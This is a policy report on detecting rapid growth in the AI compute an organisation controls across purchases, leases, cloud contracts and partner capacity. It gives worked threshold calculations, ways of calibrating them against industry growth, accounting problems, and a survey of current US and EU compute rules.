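# Detecting rapid growth in AI compute across purchases, leases and cloud contracts

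## Ways of acquiring AI compute and what a growth threshold is

AI compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems. A growth threshold is a rule that takes effect when the compute available to an organisation rises by more than a set factor within a set period, for instance when it triples in six months. Most rules and proposals that regulate AI by its compute are based on size instead, and cover a developer once a model or a cluster of chips passes a fixed amount of compute. A growth threshold is meant to detect rapid expansion, and it can do so only if it counts compute from every source. Developers buy chips, lease them, rent them from cloud companies for hours or years, and get the use of them from investors and parent companies.

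### Chips, capacity and usage

Large AI systems run on AI chips, processors designed to do vast numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Nvidia's H100 cost about $34,000 at its release in 2022, and an AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by the research institute Epoch AI. A frontier project, meaning one of the most capable of its day, needs tens to hundreds of thousands of these chips. Engineers link them into clusters that each work as one machine, and house the clusters in data centres that supply electricity and cooling.

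The word "compute" covers two quantities, capacity and usage. Capacity is the maximum rate at which a set of chips can work at a given time, measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single addition or multiplication. Usage is the number of operations the chips perform over a period, measured in FLOP. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens usage to the distance a car has travelled. By the same analogy, capacity is the car's top speed. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an Nvidia A100, an older chip that can do 312 trillion operations a second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, ten thousand A100s would need roughly a year to reach 10^26 FLOP, the reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order that has since lapsed. In practice they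 would need longer, because chips do not run at peak capacity throughout real training.

Fleets mix chips of different makes and ages, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. In *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), Epoch AI divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

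A growth threshold concerns computing capacity. Capacity rises before usage does, and well before a finished model exists, because a developer needs the chips before it can start a training run. The quantity to watch is controlled compute, which is all the capacity whose use an organisation can direct, whoever owns the chips.

Regulators care about compute at all because it goes together, roughly, with what AI systems can do. Researchers have found "scaling laws", statistical regularities by which a model's errors fall as its training compute rises. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models that came out between October 2022 and March 2025, and attribute 80–90% of the performance of frontier models to compute. Across the whole sample the share was only 32%, so the link is strong at the top and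 rather loose below it. (They also relied mainly on one benchmark, a set of exam-style questions.)

Compute also has practical advantages for governance. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that officials can detect large clusters, count chips and block people from getting them, and that a handful of firms control key steps of the supply chain. Data and algorithms have none of these properties, because anyone who holds a copy can make another.

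### Five acquisition channels

The table sets out the usual pattern for each channel. Actual contracts vary, and one developer may use all five at once.

| Channel | Owner of the chips | Who directs their use | Who pays, and when | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outright purchase | The developer | The developer | The developer, mostly around delivery, sometimes with deposits long before | Chip seller's invoices; capital spending and assets in the developer's accounts |
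| Lease from a special-purpose vehicle | The vehicle | The developer | Lenders and investors fund the purchase; the developer pays rent over several years | Invoices in the vehicle's name; loan and lease agreements; lease obligations in the developer's accounts |
| Reserved cloud contract | The cloud company | The developer, up to the reserved amount | The developer, a committed sum over the term, even if chips stand idle | The contract; the provider's allocation and billing records |
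| On-demand cloud | The cloud company | The developer, for as long as it rents | The developer, by time used, usually in arrears | The provider's usage logs and bills, with little or nothing in advance |
| Capacity from an investor or partner | The investor, partner or parent company | The developer, sometimes within limits that the partner sets | Partly the partner, through investment or discounts; inside a corporate group perhaps nobody | Investment agreements; internal allocation records |

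Purchases are the easiest way of acquiring compute to trace, but they reveal little about who uses the chips. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest cloud and internet companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest users, own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A rule that covered only purchases would therefore have flagged the companies that rent hardware to them. That may be changing, as Epoch AI mentions reports that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026.

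A special-purpose vehicle is a separate company set up to own particular assets, here chips or a data centre. It raises money from lenders and investors, buys the chips and leases them to the developer, who avoids paying the full price upfront. The chip seller's order book would show an unfamiliar customer, and a reader would need the lease to learn who will run the chips.

A developer may sign a reserved cloud contract for capacity that the provider has yet to build and will bring into service in stages. Counting the capacity at signing gives earlier notice, but counting it as it enters service more accurately measures what the developer can use. A count on the last day of each quarter could miss on-demand rentals entirely, because a developer can rent chips for a few weeks and then return them. On-demand rental is probably only a supplement at frontier scale, though, because demand for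 AI chips exceeds supply and few providers can have tens of thousands of them idle.

Compute supplied by investors is the hardest to estimate from spending. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), describes three partnerships in which developers had to spend a large portion of the investment on the investor's cloud. Some agreements also gave developers discounted computing, so the sum a developer pays can understate the compute it receives. The cloud companies obtained consultation and control rights, to varying degrees, which makes it harder to tell who directs what. Within a corporate group, there may be no sale at all. Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, uses only part of Google's enormous computing fleet, and Google decides internally how to divide that fleet among the laboratory, cloud customers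 and other Google products.

### Three kinds of threshold

A size threshold applies once an amount of compute exceeds a fixed figure. For example, a developer might have to notify the government before it trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. A single-channel threshold counts only compute, or money for compute, from one channel. For example, a cloud company might have to report any customer who rents more than 50,000 H100-equivalents from it. A growth threshold applies when the compute a developer controls rises by more than a set factor within a set period, called the measurement window. For example, a developer with at least 100,000 H100-equivalents might have to file a report if its total across all channels triples within six months. The numbers in the last two examples are only illustrations. The minimum of 100,000 is a floor, which exempts small developers such as a start-up that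 goes from ten chips to forty.

These kinds overlap, because "size" and "growth" describe what triggers a rule, while "single-channel" describes what it counts. The cloud example is therefore also a size threshold. A growth rule could also cover a single channel, but a developer could avoid triggering a rule on purchases by keeping them flat and signing a cloud contract. This is called channel switching, and it is the reason for defining growth over the total across all channels.

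Nearly all published thresholds are amounts rather than growth rates. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements. Four of them set numerical thresholds for banning training, all between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP, and some of these four also limit processing speed. None of the proposals includes a trigger based on growth in an organisation's total compute.

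Some related proposals do involve growth. A forum post, *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, proposes a ceiling on the largest permitted training run that would rise by 0.2 orders of magnitude (58%) a year, doubling every 18 months. The ceiling would rise on a fixed schedule, regardless of how fast any one organisation adds chips. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) makes a case for a threshold on the rate of AI progress, but this is progress in capabilities, which researchers infer from test scores. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, published an argument for aiming frontier AI law at large developers as entities rather than at single models. Counting all the compute a developer controls suits that approach better than it suits a rule about training runs.

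### What an early warning would be for

Thresholds set at a fixed amount of compute become outdated as AI development grows. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the EU's threshold has stayed at 10^25 FLOP while the compute used for frontier training runs has doubled about every six months. A threshold set as a growth factor becomes outdated more slowly, although someone would still have to revise it if the industry's normal pace of growth changed.

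The larger advantage of a growth threshold is that it can give earlier warning, because new chips have to arrive before a model can be trained on them. A threshold on test scores is crossed only after the more capable model exists, as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* acknowledges. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) argue that know-your-customer checks, which require cloud companies to establish who their customers are, would help governments spot sudden advances in capability and respond faster.

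Setting a growth threshold is difficult because ordinary growth in this industry is already very fast. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, and in November 2026 it put the growth of Anthropic's compute spending at about fourfold a year. A useful threshold has to be calibrated to distinguish unusual growth from these ordinary rates.

Crossing a growth threshold could have consequences ranging from mild to severe. The mildest is a report on which chips are involved, where they are, what contracts cover them and what they are for. An inspection would check the report against the data centre or the provider's records. An evaluation would test the developer's models for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks. The most severe consequence is a limit on what the developer may do. For example, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the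 US frontier* suggests a rule that companies may use a model for AI research only if it finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. The proposed rule does not depend on compute growth, but a growth threshold could in principle trigger a similar restriction.

The milder responses suit the signal better, since a company's compute may triple because its chatbot has become popular. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly equally between research and development and inference (running finished models for users), and an observer can't tell from a rise in the total which half grew. Providers could help tell the two apart to some extent. Heim and colleagues explain that clusters that serve users need constant internet traffic, whereas clusters in training typically read data from local storage. Still, a false alarm is tolerable if the company only has to fill in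 a form and take a phone call, but not if it has to halt its work.

### The objection from better algorithms

The main objection to all compute rules is that capability can rise without more compute, because better training methods and data let developers reach the same performance with fewer operations. A developer that made its training ten times as efficient without acquiring more compute would in effect have ten times the compute for its next model, and a growth threshold would not detect this.

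Nobody knows exactly how fast this happens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found gains of 2–6× a year, alongside growth of about 5× a year in the compute used for the largest training runs. Epoch AI's newsletter essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, but calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) includes a direct calculation with a median of about 10× and a range from 2× to 400×, but warns that the method is unreliable.

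The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to match a level of capability some model has already reached falls by about 60× a year. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* holds the data and the model size fixed, which excludes gains from better data, and gets about 1.6×.

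If the high figures are right, size thresholds will be hard to sustain. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes how regulators must keep lowering the threshold, and how dangerous training then becomes possible on small clusters that nobody monitors. In the last stage it describes, a single consumer graphics chip is enough, and governing AI through compute is no longer feasible.

Efficiency gains do less to weaken a rule aimed at large developers, at least for now. Mertens and colleagues found that efficiency gains common to the whole field amounted to a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024. Over roughly the same period, the compute behind the best-scoring model grew by a factor of nearly 5,000. Efficiency mattered far more for small models: among major developers, the compute needed to reach one modest score fell fiftyfold. Heim and colleagues distinguish between absolute and relative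 capability. Any given ability comes to require less compute and spreads, but as long as more compute keeps improving results, the most capable systems will probably come from the few organisations with the most compute. Efficiency gains may also depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the gains from 2017 to 2023 to two innovations that help more the more compute a developer has. That would make chips a better signal than the headline efficiency rates suggest, though the result rests on small experiments and a long extrapolation.

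Evidence from 2025 onwards is less favourable to compute thresholds. According to the Epoch AI essay, capabilities had improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that laws based on pretraining (the first and largest phase of training) become less effective as companies turn to "reasoning" models, which do more computation while answering. This counts against thresholds on training runs more than against a threshold on total capacity, because reasoning also needs chips, and controlled compute includes the chips used to answer users as well as those used to train models.

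Defenders of compute thresholds usually reply that compute is a first filter, not a measure of risk. Heim and Koessler want regulators to use a threshold to choose which developers to scrutinize, through notifications and model evaluations, and then use the results to decide which safeguards a developer must adopt. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly says of thresholds in general that most risks vary continuously, that any cut-off is a compromise, and that a usable one must rest on something measurable.

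The reply deals well with false alarms, because a harmless developer passes the second stage, but it does much less about misses, because a developer who never trips the filter never reaches it. According to Heim and colleagues, AlphaFold 2, which surpassed human experts at predicting the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of what a model like GPT-4 needed. A specialised system of that size with dangerous uses would not show up as growth in anyone's total compute.

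## How a growth threshold works, with a numerical example

To apply a growth threshold, a regulator adds up the compute that an organisation controls through every channel, does the same for an earlier date, and divides the later total by the earlier one. The total at time t is

C(t) = owned(t) + leased(t) + cloud(t) + partner-supplied(t)

with every term in H100-equivalents. An organisation crosses the threshold when

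C(t) / C(t − w) > k and C(t) > F

where w is the measurement window, k is the growth factor and F is the floor. The examples below use a window of six months, a factor of 2 and a floor of 50,000. These values are invented, as is the developer they apply to.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has these holdings, in H100-equivalents, and receives nothing from partners.

| Channel | 1 January | 1 July | Growth |
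|---|---|---|---|
| Owned | 60,000 | 70,000 | 1.17× |
| Leased | 30,000 | 70,000 | 2.33× |
| Cloud | 10,000 | 110,000 | 11× |
| Total | 100,000 | 250,000 | 2.5× |

The developer's compute has grown by a factor of 2.5 in six months and is far above the floor, so it crosses the threshold. If the rule counted only purchases, the growth factor would be 1.17, because 140,000 of the 150,000 H100-equivalents the developer added would be left out.

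Growth in the total is an average of the growth in each channel, weighted by that channel's share of the total at the start:

0.6 × 1.17 + 0.3 × 2.33 + 0.1 × 11 = 2.5

The total therefore cannot more than double unless at least one channel does. A regulator could set a separate growth rule for every channel and still detect everything that a rule on the total would. But it would need the same records and get more false alarms. For example, if the developer had given up 20,000 owned chips and 10,000 leased ones and rented 30,000 more from a cloud company, its cloud capacity would have quadrupled while its total stayed at 100,000.

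Purchases can also rise without any expansion. Suppose the January holdings of 60,000 owned, 30,000 leased and 10,000 in the cloud become 90,000, 5,000 and 5,000, perhaps because the developer bought chips that it used to lease. Purchases have grown 1.5 times, but the total is still 100,000. Lowering the factor would not fix a purchase-only rule here, because any factor low enough to flag the developer that expanded, whose purchases grew 1.17 times, would also flag this one.

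### Choosing the window, the factor and the floor

A regulator has to choose the window and the growth factor together. If a developer's compute grows steadily by a factor of g each year, it grows by g^(w/12) over w months, so doubling in six months is the same pace as quadrupling in a year or growing 1.41 times in three months. When growth is perfectly steady, it makes no difference which of these thresholds the regulator picks.

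Compute tends to grow in jumps, because a large block of chips enters service when a data centre opens or expands. Epoch AI records that the Colossus 1 site in Memphis went from about 100,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents between September 2024 and February 2025. A short window would flag many ordinary deliveries like this. A long window spreads each jump over more time, so the developer in the example, which grew to 2.5 times its starting level in six months, would not cross a threshold of 4 times in twelve months unless it went on to exceed 400,000. Six months is a compromise, and the arithmetic does not establish it as the right length.

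How often the regulator compares holdings also matters. Suppose it does so only on 1 January and 1 July. A developer has 100,000 H100-equivalents until the end of May, 170,000 on 1 July and 320,000 from 1 August to the following January. The two comparisons give growth factors of 1.7 and 1.88, so the developer never crosses the threshold, although its compute more than tripled between late May and early August. A rolling window, which compares each month's holdings with those six months earlier, would give 3.2 in August, but it requires monthly records instead of half-yearly ones.

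The floor determines who has to keep those records. A developer just below a floor of 50,000 H100-equivalents could still carry out a large training run. By Epoch AI's conversion figures, one H100 is equal to about 3.2 of the older A100s. Together with Heim and Koessler's figure for the A100, this implies that 50,000 H100-equivalents would perform 10^26 FLOP in a little over three weeks at full speed, and in somewhat longer under real conditions. A lower floor would cover more of the developers who could train at this scale, but also many more start-ups and research institutes that have no intention of doing so.

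The floor in the formula above applies to the later total, so a developer that grows from 10,000 to 60,000 H100-equivalents crosses the threshold. If the floor applied to the starting total, that developer would be exempt despite growing sixfold.

### How fast is ordinary growth?

The table converts several growth trends estimated by Epoch AI into growth over half a year by taking the square root of each annual figure. This shows which factors ordinary developers would stay below.

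| Quantity | Growth per year | Growth per six months |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of the leading AI supercomputers, since 2019 | 2.5× | 1.58× |
| Capacity of the largest AI data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3× | 1.81× |
| Total AI computing capacity worldwide, since 2022 | 3.3× | 1.82× |
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× (90% interval 4–6×) | 2.24× (2–2.45×) |

With a factor of 2, a developer whose compute grew as fast as the leading supercomputers would stay somewhat below the threshold. A developer that only kept pace with frontier training compute would cross it every half-year. Crossing it would then show little more than that the developer was at the frontier, which a size threshold could show more simply.

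The trends differ because they measure different things. The 2.5 figure comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which drew on a dataset of over 500 individual systems, and a large developer uses several such systems at once. Training compute is the compute used to train a single model, and it can grow faster than a developer's fleet if training runs last longer or use a larger share of the chips.

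The most relevant quantity is the growth of one developer's whole fleet, but the record of that growth is very short. OpenAI's rough quadrupling in each of 2024 and 2025 amounts to about 2 times per half-year, right at the threshold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) warns that there is too little evidence to draw stable trend lines for frontier developers. The record on training compute is much longer, but even there, growth estimates over short periods are very uncertain. In an analysis with data up to May 2024, Epoch AI estimated growth since February 2022 at 4.4 times a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 11.8. That interval is equivalent to 1.2 to 3.4 times per half-year.

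*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical model of agreements to restrain AI development, assumes the same pace, with total installed compute doubling every six months. At that rate, any developer that held its share of the total constant would exactly double its compute in each window, and a slightly early delivery would push it over the threshold.

One response is to raise the factor to 3, which corresponds to ninefold growth a year and is well above every trend in the table. But the developer in the worked example would then fall below the threshold despite adding 150,000 H100-equivalents. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much additional compute speeds up research. In its calibration, *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that the pace of capability research rises with the square root of the compute devoted to it, so quadrupling the compute only doubles the pace. The example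 developer's research would then be about 1.6 times as fast as before if it kept the same share of its chips on research. This makes a high factor easier to defend, but the square-root relationship is an assumption of the model, not a measurement.

The unit of measurement can also decide whether a developer crosses the threshold. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, computing capacity in 8-bit operations grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year, while capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks) grew by a factor of 4.6. The figures differ because inference also depends on a chip's memory and on how fast chips communicate with one another. These annual rates correspond to factors of 1.6 and 2.1 over six months. A developer whose fleet matched these averages would therefore grow by less than a factor of 2 in H100-equivalents but by more than that in inference capacity.

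Counting chips without converting them would be worse. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the number of Google TPU chips Broadcom shipped rose by about 65%, while their total computing power doubled because the newer chips are more powerful. A developer that replaced 100,000 A100s with 100,000 H100s would more than triple its compute without changing its chip count.

### A fixed factor or one relative to the industry

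Size thresholds can go out of date quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% interval: 103 to 306), and 81 trained with more than 10^26 FLOP (45 to 148). The number of models newly exceeding the thresholds also rises every year. According to the paper, this could strain governments' capacity to enforce the rules and burden a growing number of developers.

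The same paper looked at thresholds that move with the frontier, such as one that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. The median forecast is that such a threshold would cover 14 to 16 models a year, with little change over time. These figures are from early 2025 and count models, whereas a growth threshold applies to organisations, so they show the direction of the problem more than its size.

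A growth factor goes out of date only when the pace of growth changes, and that pace has slowed considerably. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter was growing roughly 6 times a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Those rates correspond to half-year growth factors of 2.45 and 1.58. If a regulator had set the half-year threshold at 2.5 in 2023 to stay just above the market, a developer could now grow more than sixfold a year without filing a report.

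The alternative is to divide a developer's growth by its industry's growth and set the threshold on that ratio. Suppose the threshold is 1.5. If the industry grows 2.5 times a year, it grows 1.58 times in six months. The example developer grew 2.5 times in those six months, so its ratio is 2.5 / 1.58 = 1.58, and it crosses the threshold. If the industry grows 5 times a year, it grows 2.24 times in six months. The ratio is then 2.5 / 2.24 = 1.12, and the same developer with the same chips does not cross.

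A relative threshold can detect outliers but not a general acceleration. If the five largest developers all tripled their compute in six months, none would cross the threshold, because each would have grown exactly as much as its peers. This case matters most to anyone worried about a race between developers. A regulator could cover it by adding a fixed growth threshold, say 3 times in six months regardless of what others do, but would then have to keep that number up to date as well.

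A relative threshold also needs a good figure for the industry's growth. That figure should leave out the developer under examination, because the largest developers are a sizeable part of the industry. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone had around 10–15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If a developer with a 15% share grows fivefold while everyone else grows by a factor of 1.58, it has grown 3.2 times as much as the others, but only 2.4 times as much as a total that includes itself. To calculate the industry figure, the regulator has to collect data on many organisations before it can apply the rule to one.

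One compromise is to fix the factor but revise it by a set formula, for instance once a year from published growth figures. Developers would then know the factor in advance, which they would not under a purely relative rule. Existing law offers little precedent for such a formula. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the EU's AI Act allows updates to its size threshold but contains no formula for adjusting it automatically.

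### Growth that stays below the threshold

A developer whose compute grows by a factor of 1.9 every six months never crosses a threshold of 2. Starting from 100,000 H100-equivalents, it has 190,000 after six months, 361,000 after a year, 686,000 after eighteen months and 1.3 million after two years, 13 times its starting amount. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites growth by a factor of 350 million over 13 years in the compute used to train frontier systems. That averages a factor of 2.13 every six months, so steady growth at that pace would never have crossed a threshold of 2.2.

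One remedy is to add a second, longer window. If the rule also applied to growth of more than 10 times in two years, a developer that had been static and then began growing at 1.9 times per half-year would cross the threshold after about 21 months. That is late, and the second window works only if ordinary growth is slow. If the industry grows 2.5 times a year, a typical developer grows 6.25 times in two years and stays below the second threshold, but at 4 times a year it grows 16 times and crosses it. Each extra window also requires older records and adds another chance of a false alarm.

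Adding a size threshold to the growth threshold would be simpler. A size threshold of 500,000 H100-equivalents would apply at any growth rate and would cover the same developer after about 15 months. However, officials would have to keep raising it. By Epoch AI's median estimates, the smallest of the five leading laboratories already had 615,000 at the end of 2025, so the threshold would cover all five from the first day. That may not be a serious drawback. A developer growing at 1.9 times per half-year grows 3.6 times a year, slightly more slowly than some of its rivals, and is worth watching because of the size it reaches.

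An organisation with no compute six months ago has a starting total of zero, so its growth factor cannot be calculated. The simplest fix is to raise any starting total below F/k (here 25,000) to that number. This changes nothing for existing developers, because any that rise from under 25,000 to over 50,000 have more than doubled. A newcomer then crosses the threshold as soon as it passes the floor of 50,000.

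The repair creates false alarms when companies reorganise. A developer that moved its 100,000 chips into a newly founded subsidiary would cross the threshold without adding any chips, unless the subsidiary inherited the developer's history. The regulator must also choose how to treat the history of merged companies. If it adds together both companies' past holdings, a merger correctly shows no growth in the number of chips. But the merged company can now use both fleets on one model, which a regulator may well want to know about.

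The more obvious way to avoid reporting is to split compute among affiliates. Three affiliates with 45,000 H100-equivalents each are all below the floor of 50,000, but together they have 135,000. If each had 15,000 six months earlier, the group has tripled its compute without any affiliate having to report. An aggregation rule closes this gap by counting all compute under common control together, so the group grows from 45,000 to 135,000 and crosses the threshold.

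The hard part of an aggregation rule is defining control. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) treats several legal entities in a formal partnership as one developer, which misses entities that cooperate without a signed agreement. A broader definition based on ownership stakes could group too many entities together. If a cloud company held shares in two competing laboratories, a careless rule would merge the laboratories into one organisation, and ordinary growth at one could trigger a report from both.

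### Deciding which chips count

All of these calculations assume that someone can determine how much compute a developer controls. Casper and colleagues propose seven principles for how to account for the cost and compute of developing a model. Their definition of development excludes hardware procurement, so the principles need some adaptation to work for counting chips. No regulator has put them into practice in this form.

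Their first principle is to count everything a project uses, including failed experiments and models trained only to teach other models. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model whose developers reported direct costs of under $6 million, which left out the cost of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model from which V3 had learned. For the same reason, they reject guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that would exclude repeated computations and discarded versions. When measuring capacity, this principle means counting idle reserved chips, small research clusters and chips that serve customers, since a developer could otherwise move growth into an exempt category.

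Two of the exemptions that Casper and colleagues propose transfer less well to a count of chips. The first would let developers leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, so that safety testing does not push a model over a threshold. An exemption for "safety chips" would be easy to abuse, because the same chip can run safety tests one day and train a more capable model the next. The second would let developers leave out open models and datasets that they get for free, except perhaps those they released themselves in the previous six months or so. This exemption has no direct equivalent for chips. The nearest case is a developer that pays for answers from another company's model and trains on them. Casper and colleagues would count the compute used to produce those answers, estimating it if necessary, but a count of controlled compute leaves it out because the buyer does not direct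 the chips.

The most common counting error is to count the same chip for both its owner and its tenant. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1 but has rented the whole site to Anthropic. Counting its roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents for both companies would overstate the owner's compute and, under a relative threshold, the industry's as well. Assigning each chip to one controller at a time avoids this. A company adds the chips it leases or rents from others and subtracts those it rents out. If the example developer had rented 20,000 of its 70,000 owned chips to another firm by July, its total would be 230,000 and its growth would be 2.3 times.

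A developer could exploit this by renting chips to a friendly company shortly before the measurement and taking them back afterwards. Counting chips towards the owner's total whenever the owner can recall them at short notice would prevent this, but it would deliberately count some chips twice.

Control over compute is sometimes divided. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, and OpenAI receives part of the revenue but does not operate the chips. Epoch AI estimates that including Microsoft's share would add around 25% to OpenAI's compute. For a growth threshold, whether a regulator includes such a share matters less than whether it does so consistently. Adding 25% in both January and July leaves the example developer's growth at 2.5 times, because the increase cancels out when July's compute is divided by January's. Adding it only in July raises the growth to 3.1 times.

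Dates complicate the count as much as ownership does. Suppose only 40,000 of the example developer's 110,000 cloud chips are in service by July, and the provider will deliver the remaining 70,000 later. Counting signed contracts gives a July total of 250,000 chips, or growth of 2.5 times. Counting only working chips gives 180,000, or growth of 1.8 times, which is below the threshold. Either method is defensible if the same one is used for both January and July. A regulator could ask for both series.

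Chips that a seller has shipped may not be running. Epoch AI estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million of them were working, and if it takes two, about 12 million. Installation times also change. CoreWeave, a cloud company, took about three months to install chips in May 2025 but only weeks by the end of that year. When a supplier speeds up, a developer's working chips grow in a burst even if its orders have not changed. Epoch AI's sales estimates also do not explicitly subtract retired chips. This probably has little effect on the worldwide total, but if a developer replaced its whole fleet with an equal amount of new compute, a count that included the retired chips would show its compute doubling.

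Spending can overstate or understate growth in compute, although invoices are easier to audit than chips. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in 2026, so a developer that rented the same chips throughout would have paid 30% more for no extra compute. At those prices, a threshold of 2 on spending would flag a developer whose compute had grown only 1.54 times. Epoch AI also found that computing performance per dollar of chips sold improved by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation. At that rate, a developer that bought twice as much new compute as it did six months earlier would have spent only about 1.6 times as much, and would stay below the threshold. Total capital spending is even less precise, because part of it pays for future data centres, electricity contracts and the upkeep of existing systems, as Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026)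 points out.

Casper and colleagues nevertheless want separate thresholds for cost and compute, each able to trigger a rule on its own, so that one can compensate for errors or fraud in the other. For example, a developer that buys a service may not know how much compute the provider used, but it knows the price. Casper and colleagues also want developers to file itemised reports that an auditor can check, with reasons for every estimate and exemption, and they want officials to revisit the thresholds and accounting standards as often as every quarter or half-year. For a growth threshold, such a report would list each channel's chips by type, location, owner and date of entry into service, along with the rent paid. An auditor could then tell whether a developer had acquired more chips or was paying more for the same ones.

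## What current laws and proposals count

None of the laws and proposals in the table below sets a threshold for growth in an organisation's total compute. Most apply a size threshold to a single model, a single cluster or a quantity of exported chips. The table includes two recent proposals not yet mentioned in this report. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* is a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), and *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* is a 2026 conference paper that adapts ideas from bank regulation.

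| Rule or proposal | Status, December 2026 | What it counts | Size or change |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Revoked in January 2025 | Large training runs; single large clusters | Size |
| US Commerce Department reporting proposal (2024) | Not finalised before the order's revocation | The same, including plans for the next six months | Size |
| EU AI Act | In force | Compute used to train one model | Size |
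| California and New York laws | In force; effective from January 2027 | Compute used to train one model, plus the developer's revenue | Size |
| AI Diffusion Rule (2025) | Never enforced, rescinded in November 2026 | Chips exported to a country or company | Size, with one annual limit |
| Draft US export rule (2026) | Withdrawn in March 2026 | Chips exported to a foreign buyer | Size |
| US remote-access rule (2026) | In force since November 2026 | Data-centre compute supplied to certain foreign companies | Size |
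| Carnegie proposal (2025) | Proposal | Annual spending on AI research or compute | Size |
| ARI blueprint | Proposal | Compute used to train one model, plus training spending | Size |
| Anthropic's policy before 2026 | Replaced | Effective compute behind a model | Change |
| *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* | Proposal | Speed of capability scaling | Change |
| AI Futures Project proposal (2026) | Proposal | Shares of a company's compute, by use | Neither |

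### Reports on large clusters

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, came closest to creating a general duty to report computing capacity. It directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from anyone who would "acquire, develop, or possess" a large computing cluster (Federal Register, 2023). These reports had to include the cluster's location and total computing power. Companies that developed powerful general-purpose models separately had to report their training plans, security measures and safety tests.

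Until Commerce wrote its own definition, the cluster duty covered machines that were in one data centre, were networked at more than 100 gigabits a second and could together perform 10^20 operations a second. About 100,000 H100s reach that rate in 16-bit arithmetic, long the standard for training, as do about 50,000 in 8-bit arithmetic. The order did not specify which precision to use. At full speed, such a cluster could perform 10^26 operations in less than twelve days.

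The reporting duty applied to each cluster separately, so a developer could expand a great deal without reporting anything. The developer in the worked example had 250,000 H100-equivalents by July. If it had spread them evenly over six sites, each would have held about 42,000, too few to report under either way of counting.

In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a permanent reporting system (Federal Register, 2024). Every quarter, companies would have had to tell BIS about any training run above 10^26 operations and any large cluster under way or planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions, and companies would have had 30 days to answer. A company that had filed once would have had to keep filing for seven more quarters, if only to confirm that it had nothing new to report. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies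 exceeded the thresholds at the time.

The proposal also changed the definition of a cluster. It raised the minimum connection speed to 300 gigabits a second and dropped the requirement that all the machines be in one data centre, so two linked buildings could have counted as one cluster. This would have closed part of the gap in the six-site example, but only for sites with fast enough connections between them.

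The six-month outlook would have been the most useful part for early warning, since a developer would have had to declare a cluster before it was running. BIS could also have compared successive filings to work out how fast a company's reportable clusters were growing, but the proposal did not require this, and the result would have left out every cluster below the threshold. The topics that BIS's questions had to cover were also about models: training plans, protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), safety tests and other risks. BIS could have asked about the size of each cluster as well, but it did not have to.

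#### Did the duty cover a cloud tenant?

Neither the order nor the proposal clearly answers this. The proposal's page of definitions does not define "acquiring" or "possession". A developer that leased a cluster would probably have been covered, because in US commercial law a lease of goods transfers the right to possess and use them. A cloud customer is a harder case because the provider keeps the chips in its own building and sells a service. On an ordinary reading, the provider possesses the cluster, not the customer.

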